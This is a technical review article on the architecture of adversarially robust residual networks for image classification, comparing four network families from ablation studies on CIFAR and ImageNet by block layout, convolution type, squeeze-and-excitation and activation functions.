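# Robust Residual Network Families Built from Architecture Ablations, and How Their Gains Held Up

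## Adversarial training, residual networks and the four families

Robust residual networks are image classifiers designed to keep giving the right answer when someone tampers slightly with the image. An ordinary classifier may recognise a truck in a photograph, then call it a frog after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. Most work on this weakness has focused on how networks are trained. Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups studied architecture instead, meaning the number of layers, their width and how they connect. They trained well over a thousand networks, mostly changing one design choice at a time (an ablation study), and combined the best choices into four families: RobustWRN, RobustResNet, RobArch and the "Ra" networks. Each family beat the standard networks of its day on robustness tests.

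### Adversarial examples and how networks train on them

For an image $x$ that a classifier correctly puts in class $y$, an adversarial example is any image $x'$ that the classifier puts in a different class and that lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on how far an attacker may move the image. Tests in this field mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any colour value of any pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8 levels.

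Adversarial training makes the network learn from such images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), while the trainer looks for weights that keep that largest loss low (the outer minimum).

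Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point near the image and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the attacker should move each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of that gradient and moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$, then the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the clean image, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. The value must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient there is positive, however small, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. A negative gradient would have taken it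 to 105. PGD updates all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image this way at once.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 such images in ten classes, using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of the clean test images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of the same images under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy). The method is slow because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) reported in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

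Four versions of the method recur in the architecture studies. Standard adversarial training (SAT) is the version of Mądry and colleagues, which computes the loss on the perturbed image alone. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps the loss on the clean image and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

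MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training) puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Fast-AT replaces the many PGD steps with one large step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and also shortens the rest of training.

The choice among these can change robust accuracy by more than nine percentage points without any change to the architecture. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network as Mądry and colleagues and set the weight $1/\lambda$ to 6. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 47.04% to 56.61%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.30% to 84.92%. With a weight of 1, robust accuracy was 49.14% and clean accuracy was 88.64%.

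### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD is used to test networks as well as to train them, and for some years a PGD score was the usual evidence for a new defence. These scores can overstate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed this to two causes. PGD keeps its step size fixed, although the best size differs from network to network. It also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. When the probability of the correct class is very close to 1, the computed gradient can be exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in even if adversarial examples lie close by.

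Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune anything for a particular defence. One is a version of PGD (APGD) that begins with steps of twice the limit and halves them when progress stalls. Another runs the same procedure on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

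The $z$ values are the network's raw scores for the classes, and $\pi$ ranks them from highest to lowest. Dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores cancels the scores' overall scale, so extreme confidence no longer stops the attack from working. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

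Croce and Hein ran the attack ensemble on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the difference exceeded ten points. Standard adversarially trained networks held up much better, but their robust accuracy also fell, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43% to 53.08% for the TRADES network. Increasing a PGD attack from 20 to 1,000 steps had lowered the TRADES figure only from 56.61% to 56.43%, while the ensemble's more varied attacks lowered it by more than three further points. Many of the gains in the architecture studies are one to three points, so it matters which attack was used to measure them.

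Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built the public leaderboard RobustBench on AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (2020) reports evaluations of more than 120 models and describes a library from which anyone can load more than 80 of them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard shows the best known accuracy for each defence next to the AutoAttack figure, so a stronger attack can correct an entry. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench remains the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but it lists only robust models, with no ordinary networks for reference.

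The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. It is 4/255 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of bigger photographs in 1,000 classes. A robust accuracy of 50% on ImageNet is therefore not equivalent to 50% on either CIFAR dataset, because the classification task is harder but the attack is weaker.

### A residual network from stem to classifier

All four families descend from the residual network, or ResNet. Its unit is the block, a short stack of two or three convolutions (layers that slide small filters across the image) with a skip connection around it. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, write the block as

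$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l)$$

where $x_l$ is what enters block $l$, $W_l$ are the block's weights and $F$ is what its convolutions compute. The skip connection is the bare $x_l$ in the sum. The block only has to learn a correction to its input, and gradients can flow back past it during training, which is why very deep stacks of such blocks still train.

The wide residual network (WRN) that Zagoruyko and Komodakis designed for CIFAR takes a 32×32 image as input. Its first layer, the stem, is a single 3×3 convolution that turns the three colour channels into 16. Three stages follow, each a series of blocks that work at one resolution: 32×32 in the first, 16×16 in the second and 8×8 in the third. The number of channels doubles each time the resolution halves. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over the whole image, and a final layer turns these averages into one score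 per class.

The name WRN-34-10 gives the number of convolutional layers and the widening factor. A widening factor of 10 gives the three stages 160, 320 and 640 channels instead of the original 16, 32 and 64. Each stage has five blocks of two convolutions, which accounts for 30 of the 34 layers. The other four are the stem and one convolution on the skip path at the start of each stage, where the number of channels changes. Every depth includes these four, so WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage and WRN-70-16 has eleven.

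The architecture studies use "depth" for the number of blocks in a stage and "width" for its number of channels or its widening factor. The number of parameters grows linearly with depth but quadratically with width. Computation also depends on the stage, because blocks in early stages process larger feature maps. Studies on ImageNet commonly start from ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters and four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Before the first stage, its stem applies a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer, each of which halves the resolution.

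### How one network became the default

Wide residual networks became established because of their accuracy on clean images. Earlier residual networks had grown thinner and deeper, up to a thousand layers, but each added layer improved accuracy only a little. Zagoruyko and Komodakis showed that adding width worked better. The error rate of their WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 was 0.92 percentage points lower than that of a 1,001-layer ResNet. Their WRN-40-4 also beat that ResNet with slightly fewer parameters, and it trained eight times faster.

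Adversarial training gave researchers another reason to use wide networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a network with too little capacity, when trained on PGD examples, ended up predicting the same class for every image, even when it learned well from clean images. They explained that a decision boundary that has to stay outside a small box around every training image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images. For CIFAR-10, they made a ResNet's layers ten times wider.

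Later papers copied this choice from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues stated that they used the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) used it to match Zhang and colleagues. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) compared its method with TRADES and MART on it, and added only a deeper version, WRN-58-10. Reusing the network was good practice for testing a new loss, since a fair comparison needs the same network for both methods. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, also cite a gain of roughly three to five points for the wide network over ordinary ResNets.

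But because of this habit, researchers hardly examined the network itself. Its equal number of blocks in every stage and its uniform widening came from work on clean images, and the compute needed for adversarial training discouraged researchers from trying hundreds of alternatives. A few studies tested single elements, such as smoother activation functions or greater depth, mostly on one or two network sizes. In August 2023, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues) still called the 2016 design the most studied convolutional architecture in adversarial training.

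### The four families

The RobustWRN study, by Huang and colleagues, was the first large search. Starting from WRN-34-10, the team gave each of the three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations. They then varied the width of one stage at a time.

A different first author named Huang led the RobustResNet study, so it is safer to tell the two studies apart by the names of their network families. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined the design of the block as well as the stages, and repeated their experiments with different random seeds to see how much of the difference between results was noise. Most of the networks they trained came from testing 343 depth settings and 512 width settings.

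Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) moved the search to ImageNet in *RobArch*. They objected that earlier studies had let network size vary along with design, so nobody could tell which had produced the gain. They therefore kept almost every candidate near the size of ResNet-50. Fast-AT made a search on this scale practical because it can train a ResNet-50 in under 13 hours. They then used full adversarial training on the final networks.

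The same first author introduced the Ra networks seven months later. That work returns to CIFAR with a shorter list of rules and applies it to both ResNets and WRNs. The two papers report identical ImageNet AutoAttack scores for their small, medium and large networks (44.14%, 46.26% and 48.94%), so their ImageNet scores amount to a single result.

| Family | Study and date | Data | Networks trained in the search | What varied | What stayed fixed |
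|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustWRN | Huang and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 for the search; CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as checks | 125 depth settings, plus width settings | Blocks and channels per stage | WRN block; SAT with 10-step PGD |
| RobustResNet (A1 to A4) | Huang and colleagues, December 2022 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | Over 1,200 | Block layout, convolution type, activation, normalisation; depth and width per stage | Three-stage skeleton; a 100-epoch recipe, usually with TRADES |
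| RobArch (S, M, L) | Peng and colleagues, January 2023 | ImageNet | Over 150 | Depth, width, stem, links between blocks, and the parts of the block | About 26 million parameters (larger kernels excepted); Fast-AT |
| Ra networks | Peng and colleagues, August 2023 | ImageNet for the search; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as further tests | Random samples of three- to six-stage networks, plus single changes to ResNet-50 | Ratio of width to depth, stem, activation, channel reweighting | About 26 million parameters; Fast-AT |

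All four searches used PGD with 10 or 20 steps to compare candidates, because it is quick, and AutoAttack mainly to evaluate the finished networks.

The studies disagree about how much architecture contributes to robustness. The RobustResNet paper holds that architectural components can matter as much as the training method, if not more. The RobArch paper argues, in effect, that such comparisons mean little unless capacity is held fixed. A leaderboard cannot resolve the disagreement, because each score comes from a single trained network and reflects the combined effect of its architecture, capacity and training recipe (the loss, data, schedule and all other training choices).

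RobustResNet-A1's score depends heavily on how it is trained. Using the plain TRADES recipe, Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 54.42%, compared with 51.66% for WRN-28-10, which needs about the same computation per image but has nearly twice the parameters. They reported 63.70% for its leaderboard entry. The extra nine points came from a longer recipe with weight averaging and 500,000 additional images. The entry ranked seventh in December 2022, and the six above it all used networks more than ten times its size. Only controlled comparisons can show how much of the 63.70% is due to the network's design, and what a plain WRN of equal size would have scored with the same training.

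## Block layout: pre-activation, basic blocks and bottlenecks

A residual network repeats one block dozens of times, so a change to the block affects nearly every layer. The designer chooses the order of operations in the block and the size and width of its convolutions. The RobustResNet study tested both choices, and RobArch tested the widths. The RobustWRN and Ra studies took their blocks from existing networks.

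### Where normalisation and activation go

Between its convolutions, a block has two kinds of cheap operation. Batch normalisation (BN) rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. The activation function, usually ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The original ResNet applies both after a convolution, which is the post-activation order:

conv → BN → ReLU → conv → BN → add the skip connection → ReLU

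Pre-activation, which the inventors of the ResNet proposed the following year, puts them in front:

BN → ReLU → conv → BN → ReLU → conv → add the skip connection

*Perturb and Correct* (2026), a paper on ensembles of networks, writes out the pre-activation block in formulas, which amount to:

$$y = \mathrm{Conv}_1(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}_1(x))), \qquad z = \mathrm{Conv}_2(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}_2(y))), \qquad \mathrm{Block}(x) = z + \mathrm{Shortcut}(x)$$

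The most important difference is at the end of the block. With post-activation, the last ReLU acts on the sum, so the block computes $x_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_l + F(x_l))$ and the skip connection no longer passes its input through unchanged. Suppose a channel holds the value 3 and the block's correction is −5, giving a sum of −2. A post-activation block turns this into 0, while a pre-activation block passes on −2. If the next block adds 4, the post-activation result is 4 and the pre-activation result is 2. In the post-activation network, a correction of −3 or −8 would also have led to 4, because the ReLU discards how far the sum falls below zero.

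Where the final ReLU in a post-activation block outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so no gradient flows back at that position through either the convolutions or the skip connection. A pre-activation block always leaves the skip path open. Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the perturbed image and to update the weights, so the order of activation and convolution may matter more there than in ordinary training.

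### Three layouts and their weight counts

A basic block has two 3×3 convolutions of equal width. In a bottleneck block, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution works at the reduced width, and another 1×1 convolution restores the original number. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. An inverted bottleneck is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

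A convolution with $k \times k$ filters that turns $a$ channels into $b$ channels has $k^2ab$ weights. For a basic block of width $w$, this gives

$$9w^2 + 9w^2 = 18w^2$$

In a standard bottleneck, the outer width is four times the inner width. With an inner width of $w$, the count is

$$4w \cdot w + 9w^2 + w \cdot 4w = 17w^2$$

In the first stage of ResNet-50 the inner width is 64, so each bottleneck has 69,632 weights. A basic block of width 64 would have 73,728. The two blocks also need nearly the same computation per image, because computation at a given resolution is proportional to the number of weights.

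Swapping one block for the other therefore hardly changes the size of the network, but the bottleneck has three convolutions instead of two, and its skip connection carries $4w$ channels instead of $w$. A basic block with a $4w$-channel skip connection would need $288w^2$ weights, about 17 times as many as the bottleneck.

An inverted bottleneck with inner width $w$ and outer width $w/4$ has $9.5w^2$ weights, of which $9w^2$ are in the 3×3 convolution. Designers usually reduce this $9w^2$ to $9w$ by using a depthwise convolution, which applies one filter to each channel.

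ResNet-50 consists of bottlenecks, and wide residual networks of basic blocks. Zagoruyko and Komodakis left out bottlenecks because they wanted to study widening, and bottlenecks are meant to make networks thinner. The closest block they tested was a 1×1, 3×3, 1×1 sequence with the same width throughout. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it had a median error of 6.06% over five runs, against 5.73% for the basic block. They concluded that blocks with similar numbers of parameters perform about equally well, and kept the pair of 3×3 convolutions. The networks in that test had about 1.5 million parameters, whereas WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million. The block usually used in adversarially trained networks was therefore chosen by comparing much smaller networks on clean images, without testing a true bottleneck.

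### What the order of operations changes

In the RobustResNet study, Huang and colleagues trained all three layouts in both orders, at four sizes. With basic blocks, these sizes are standard WRNs:

| Blocks per stage (D) | Widening factor (W) | Equivalent WRN |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | WRN-28-10 |
| 5 | 12 | WRN-34-12 |
| 7 | 14 | WRN-46-14 |
| 11 | 16 | WRN-70-16 |

They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with several seeds, using their plain TRADES recipe with a weight of 6 on the robustness term and a 10-step PGD attack. They tested with PGD-20 and CW-40, a 40-step attack that maximises a different loss, devised by Carlini and Wagner.

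Huang and colleagues report that pre-activation made the basic block substantially more robust, but they plot the difference without giving a number. All the accuracies on their chart, for both attacks, lie between roughly 50% and 57%, so the gap can only be a few points. Pre-activation gave only slight gains for bottlenecks in large networks and for inverted bottlenecks in small ones. They recommend it for all three blocks, but describe their findings as empirical and offer no theory of why the basic block benefits most.

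This recommendation does not help explain why RobustResNets beat WRNs, because WRNs already use the pre-activation order. Zagoruyko and Komodakis adopted it in 2016 because it trained faster and gave better results. Huang and colleagues list pre-activation among the improvements that their block combines, but their breakdown of the gain starts from a basic block that already has it. At the largest size, that block scores 56.78% under PGD-20, the same figure they report elsewhere for the standard WRN-70-16. The experiment supports the existing default. Switching to pre-activation would have helped only someone who was adversarially training basic blocks in the older order.

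The ImageNet families start from ResNet-50, which uses the older post-activation order. Zagoruyko and Komodakis kept that order on ImageNet because they had found no significant difference between the two on clean images in networks of fewer than 100 layers. The RobArch study ran only one related test, as part of its work on denser links between blocks. Peng and colleagues removed the last ReLU from each block to imitate pre-activation, and accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 30.07% to 26.15%. But they did not add an activation before the first convolution. Removing the same ReLU from a plain ResNet-50 also lowered accuracy by more than three points, and they suspected that the missing activation was the cause. The result is therefore weak evidence about pre-activation. If bottlenecks behave on ImageNet as they did on CIFAR-10, the older order puts these families at very little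 disadvantage.

Both orders were still in use in 2026. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, uses ResNet-18 and its pre-activation version, PreActResNet-18, in its experiments. It credits pre-activation with better gradient flow and more stable training. These are general arguments for the design, and they don't show how much robustness pre-activation adds in such a small network.

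### Basic blocks against bottlenecks

With the order fixed at pre-activation, Huang and colleagues found that basic blocks were more robust in small networks and bottlenecks in large ones. The inverted bottleneck did not beat the other two at any size, so they dropped it.

They report exact figures for the largest size, which has 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16. The basic-block network has 267 million parameters and uses 38.8 billion operations per image, while the bottleneck network has 265 million and uses 39.0 billion. The two are close because the bottleneck's inner width equals the basic block's width. Each bottleneck block therefore needs $17w^2$ weights instead of $18w^2$, as counted above, and the wider skip connections between stages make up most of the difference.

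| Dataset and test | Basic | Bottleneck | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 85.51 ± 0.19 | 85.47 ± 0.21 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 56.78 ± 0.13 | 57.49 ± 0.21 | +0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, CW-40 | 54.52 ± 0.13 | 55.07 ± 0.10 | +0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 56.93 ± 0.49 | 59.24 ± 0.36 | +2.31 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 29.76 ± 0.14 | 32.08 ± 0.26 | +2.32 |
| CIFAR-100, CW-40 | 27.24 ± 0.15 | 28.61 ± 0.17 | +1.37 |

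On CIFAR-10 the gain is small but larger than the spread between seeds, and clean accuracy does not fall. On CIFAR-100 the gain under PGD-20 is about three times as large, but clean accuracy rises by the same amount. Much of the CIFAR-100 improvement may therefore come from the network classifying more images correctly before the attack, which leaves more of them correct afterwards.

With all its additions (mainly split convolutions and a way of reweighting channels), the finished block reaches 60.48% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, 3.70 points above the basic block. The bottleneck layout accounts for 0.71 of those points, about a fifth. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for 2.32 of the 4.12 points gained, more than half.

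These shares apply to a network of 267 million parameters. RobustResNet-A1, with 19.2 million, belongs at the small end, beside WRN-28-10. At that size, going by Huang and colleagues' own comparison, the plain bottleneck was the worse choice. A1's lead over WRN-28-10 must then come mostly from what they added to the bottleneck and from how they distributed depth and width. (A1 is also much deeper than the networks in the comparison, and they did not test whether greater depth moves the point at which bottlenecks overtake basic blocks.)

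The block comparison also calls for caution because it used only TRADES. In the Ra study, Peng and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, which has bottlenecks, and a standard WRN-28-10, which has basic blocks, on CIFAR-10 under three losses. The ResNet-50 was more accurate under AutoAttack when trained with SAT (49.97% vs. 48.45%), but the WRN was more accurate with TRADES (51.79% vs. 49.91%) and MART (50.30% vs. 47.17%). The networks also differ in size, number of stages and depth, so this is a poor test of block layout. But if the training loss can reverse the ranking of two whole networks, a 0.71-point difference between two blocks may also disappear or reverse under another loss.

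### RobArch's bottleneck multipliers

In the RobArch study, Peng and colleagues used ImageNet to test how narrow the middle of a bottleneck should be by varying the bottleneck multiplier $b$. In their tables, $b$ is the inner width divided by the outer width, although the formula printed in the paper inverts this ratio. ResNet-50 has a multiplier of 0.25. A value of 1 gives all three convolutions the same width, and anything above 1 is an inverted bottleneck.

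With outer width $W$, a block has

$$bW^2 + 9b^2W^2 + bW^2 = (2b + 9b^2)\,W^2$$

weights. At $b = 0.25$ that is about $1.06W^2$, and at $b = 4$ it is $152W^2$. To stay within their fixed parameter budget, Peng and colleagues had to make the outer width much smaller as the multiplier rose. The PGD-10 scores below are at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

| Multiplier | Outer width, first and last stage | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
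|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 320, 3,136 | 53.47 | 30.11 |
| 0.25 (ResNet-50) | 256, 2,048 | 56.09 | 30.43 |
| 0.5 | 128, 1,304 | 55.31 | 30.52 |
| 1 | 64, 720 | 53.07 | 29.54 |
| 2 | 32, 384 | 51.17 | 27.32 |
| 4 | 16, 200 | 47.67 | 25.30 |
| 0.25 in stages 1–2, 2 in stages 3–4 | 256, 384 | 52.33 | 28.52 |
| 4 in stages 1–2, 0.25 in stages 3–4 | 24, 2,048 | 55.78 | 30.79 |
| 0.5 in stages 1–2, 0.25 in stages 3–4 | 128, 2,048 | 56.11 | 31.26 |

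Small differences in this table mean little. When Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 three times for the Ra study, with the same Fast-AT method, its PGD-10 accuracy averaged 30.59% with a standard deviation of 0.15. Multipliers of 0.25 and 0.5 are therefore about equally robust. The finished RobustResNets on CIFAR are at the upper end of this range. Huang, Lu and colleagues report in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness (Supplementary Materials)* that blocks in the first stage of RobustResNet-A2 have 224 channels in the middle and 448 at the output, a ratio of 0.5.

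Inverted bottlenecks with a multiplier of 4 throughout the network lower robust accuracy by 5.1 points and clean accuracy by 8.4 points, losses far too large to be noise. Peng and colleagues conclude that inverted bottlenecks harm robustness, especially in the deeper stages.

That wording needs a qualification, because clean accuracy falls along with robust accuracy. In every row of the table, robust accuracy is between 53% and 56% of clean accuracy. The inverted networks are worse classifiers in general, but an attack does not overturn a noticeably larger share of their correct answers.

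The fixed parameter budget may explain this result. These inverted bottlenecks use full 3×3 convolutions in their wide middle, which take up nearly all the weights, so the outer layers have to be narrow. With a multiplier of 4, the last stage outputs 200 channels, from which the final layer computes scores for 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels at that point. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the inverted shape from that of a very narrow skip path. A depthwise convolution in the middle would have left far more of the budget for the outer width. ConvNeXt, a more recent ImageNet design, builds its inverted bottlenecks this way, but Peng and colleagues tried depthwise convolutions only at a multiplier of 0.25.

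The networks with mixed multipliers fit this explanation. With only the first two stages inverted, the network scored 30.79%, slightly above ResNet-50. This surprised the authors, but the difference is within the seed-to-seed spread, so the two networks are tied. Those two stages hold only about 6% of the block weights in ResNet-50, and inverting them leaves the late stages at their full width. Inverting only the last two stages, which reduced the outer width at the end of the network from 2,048 channels to 384, lowered the score by 1.9 points. But early inversion can also hurt. When the late stages already had a multiplier of 2, giving the early stages the same multiplier lowered the score by another 1.2 points.

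The best setting in the table, 0.5 in the early stages and 0.25 in the late ones, beat ResNet-50 by 0.8 points with slightly fewer parameters, which is probably a real but modest gain. Peng and colleagues nevertheless used a multiplier of 0.25 in every stage of RobArch, because the mixed setting worked badly with their other changes to width.

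## Inside the block: split convolutions, activations and normalisation

The RobustResNet block outperforms a basic block mostly because it splits the 3×3 convolution and includes a module that reweights channels, rather than because of its bottleneck layout. Changing the activation function is simpler and produced larger gains on ImageNet in the RobArch and Ra studies, although the RobustResNet study had tested and rejected that change.

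### Aggregated and hierarchical convolution

An ordinary convolution computes each output channel from all the input channels. An aggregated convolution, also known as a grouped convolution, divides the channels into groups, convolves each group separately and puts the results side by side. A hierarchical convolution divides them too, but it works through the groups in order and adds each group's output to the input of the next. If $x_i$ is the input of group $i$ and $K_i$ is its convolution, the aggregated version computes $y_i = K_i(x_i)$ for every group, and the hierarchical version computes

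$$y_1 = K_1(x_1), \qquad y_i = K_i(x_i + y_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i > 1$$

(Some versions pass the first group on without convolving it.)

An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 8 input and 8 output channels needs 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 weights. Splitting the channels into four groups of two reduces this to 4 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 144. In the aggregated version, output channels 3 and 4 depend only on input channels 3 and 4. In the hierarchical version, which also has 144 weights, they depend on input channels 1 to 4, and output channels 7 and 8 depend on all eight input channels. Because the hierarchical version chains its convolutions, later groups also draw on a larger area of the input, from a 3×3 patch in the first group to as much as 9×9 in the fourth. A single layer therefore combines features of several sizes.

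Huang and colleagues tried both methods on bottlenecks with different numbers of groups, then combined them. Their block splits the middle convolution into eight hierarchical slices, and the convolution in each slice into four groups. In the first stage of RobustResNet-A2, the middle convolution has 224 channels, so each slice has 28 and each group has 7. The finished design, RobustResBlock, is a pre-activation bottleneck with this convolution, a modified squeeze-and-excitation module, ReLU and batch normalisation.

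They measured each addition on the bottleneck network of 265 million parameters:

| Block | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 CW-40 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 85.47 | 57.49 ± 0.21 | 55.07 ± 0.10 | 59.24 | 32.08 ± 0.26 | 28.61 ± 0.17 |
| + aggregated convolution | 85.47 | 57.50 ± 0.28 | 55.53 ± 0.26 | 59.27 | 31.63 ± 0.36 | 28.80 ± 0.18 |
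| + hierarchical convolution | 86.29 | 59.48 ± 0.12 | 56.94 ± 0.27 | 59.32 | 33.46 ± 0.22 | 29.65 ± 0.14 |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55 | 60.48 ± 0.00 | 57.78 ± 0.09 | 60.22 | 33.88 ± 0.03 | 29.91 ± 0.15 |

Hierarchical convolution gives the largest gain in every robustness column. On CIFAR-10 it adds 1.98 points under PGD-20, two-thirds of the block's total gain over a plain bottleneck. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative, because accuracy under PGD-20 rises by 1.83 points while clean accuracy hardly changes. The attack must therefore be overturning fewer of the network's correct answers.

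Aggregation alone has very little effect at this size. Under PGD-20, it adds 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 and subtracts 0.45 on CIFAR-100, where the spread between runs is almost as large. Only the CW-40 scores improve. Huang and colleagues still conclude, from charts covering several network sizes, that aggregated convolution consistently benefits bottlenecks. They also found that it made basic blocks slightly less robust.

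All four networks in the table have between 262 and 270 million parameters. Since splitting a convolution removes weights, the blocks must have become wider to keep the total about the same. The comparison is therefore fair in terms of size, but some of the gain may come from the extra width.

On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues gained more from aggregation. They divided the 3×3 convolutions of ResNet-50 into two groups and used the saved weights to widen the late stages, which raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.43% to 32.09%. Accuracy was lower with more groups, at 31.52% with four, 30.07% with eight, 31.03% with 16 and 30.45% with one channel per group. These scores don't follow a steady trend, so the small differences between them may not mean much, but the gain from two groups is large enough to take seriously, and RobArch uses that setting.

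Hierarchical convolution was the most productive step in RobustResBlock, but neither ImageNet study tested it, so the evidence for it comes entirely from small images. It is also unclear why it works. One possible reason is that it covers a larger patch of the input, but another RobArch experiment is evidence against this. Peng and colleagues spread the nine points of each 3×3 filter further apart (dilation), which enlarges the patch without adding weights. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell to 28.38% with a spacing of two pixels and 27.97% with three, and they suspected that a larger patch gives the attacker more input to exploit. However, dilated filters skip the pixels between those points, unlike hierarchical convolutions, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

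### Squeeze-and-excitation

The last step in the table is a squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module. It averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through two small layers and multiplies each channel by the resulting weight, between 0 and 1. The first layer reduces the number of values by a factor $r$, the reduction ratio. SE usually helps on clean images, but a standard module with $r = 16$ lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' bottleneck network under PGD-20 by 0.62 points. They suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly, so they added a skip connection around it. A channel $u$ with weight $s$ then comes out as $u + su$, so the module can at most double a channel and can never switch it off. This "residual SE" raised accuracy by 0.37 points at the same ratio. In the Ra study, Peng and colleagues argue that the extra connection is unnecessary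 and that the reduction ratio explains the conflict. On CIFAR-10, plain SE raised the PGD-20 accuracy of their WRN-22-10 by 0.88 points at $r = 4$ and lowered it by 1.21 at $r = 64$. But they still measured a gain of 0.40 at $r = 16$, where Huang and colleagues had found a loss, so the ratio cannot be the whole explanation. The two experiments also used different blocks and networks of very different sizes (27 million parameters against 265 million). On ImageNet, plain SE at $r = 4$ raised ResNet-50's PGD-10 accuracy by 2.05 points, with about 2 million extra parameters.

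### ReLU against smooth activation functions

The activation function is what keeps a stack of convolutions from collapsing into one linear operation. Three functions dominate these studies:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For an input of 1, ReLU, GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) return 1, 0.84 and 0.73, and for an input of −1 they return 0, −0.16 and −0.27. As *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) explains, SiLU approaches zero for strongly negative inputs, as ReLU does, but its slope changes continuously. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

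That jump is the usual reason for using smooth functions in adversarial training. PGD follows gradients, and a tiny change in a ReLU's input near zero can switch its gradient on or off. Smoother gradients should produce better adversarial examples and more useful weight updates. *RCR-AF* (2025), which proposes another smooth function, adds that ReLU sets negative values to zero, so some units can stop responding altogether.

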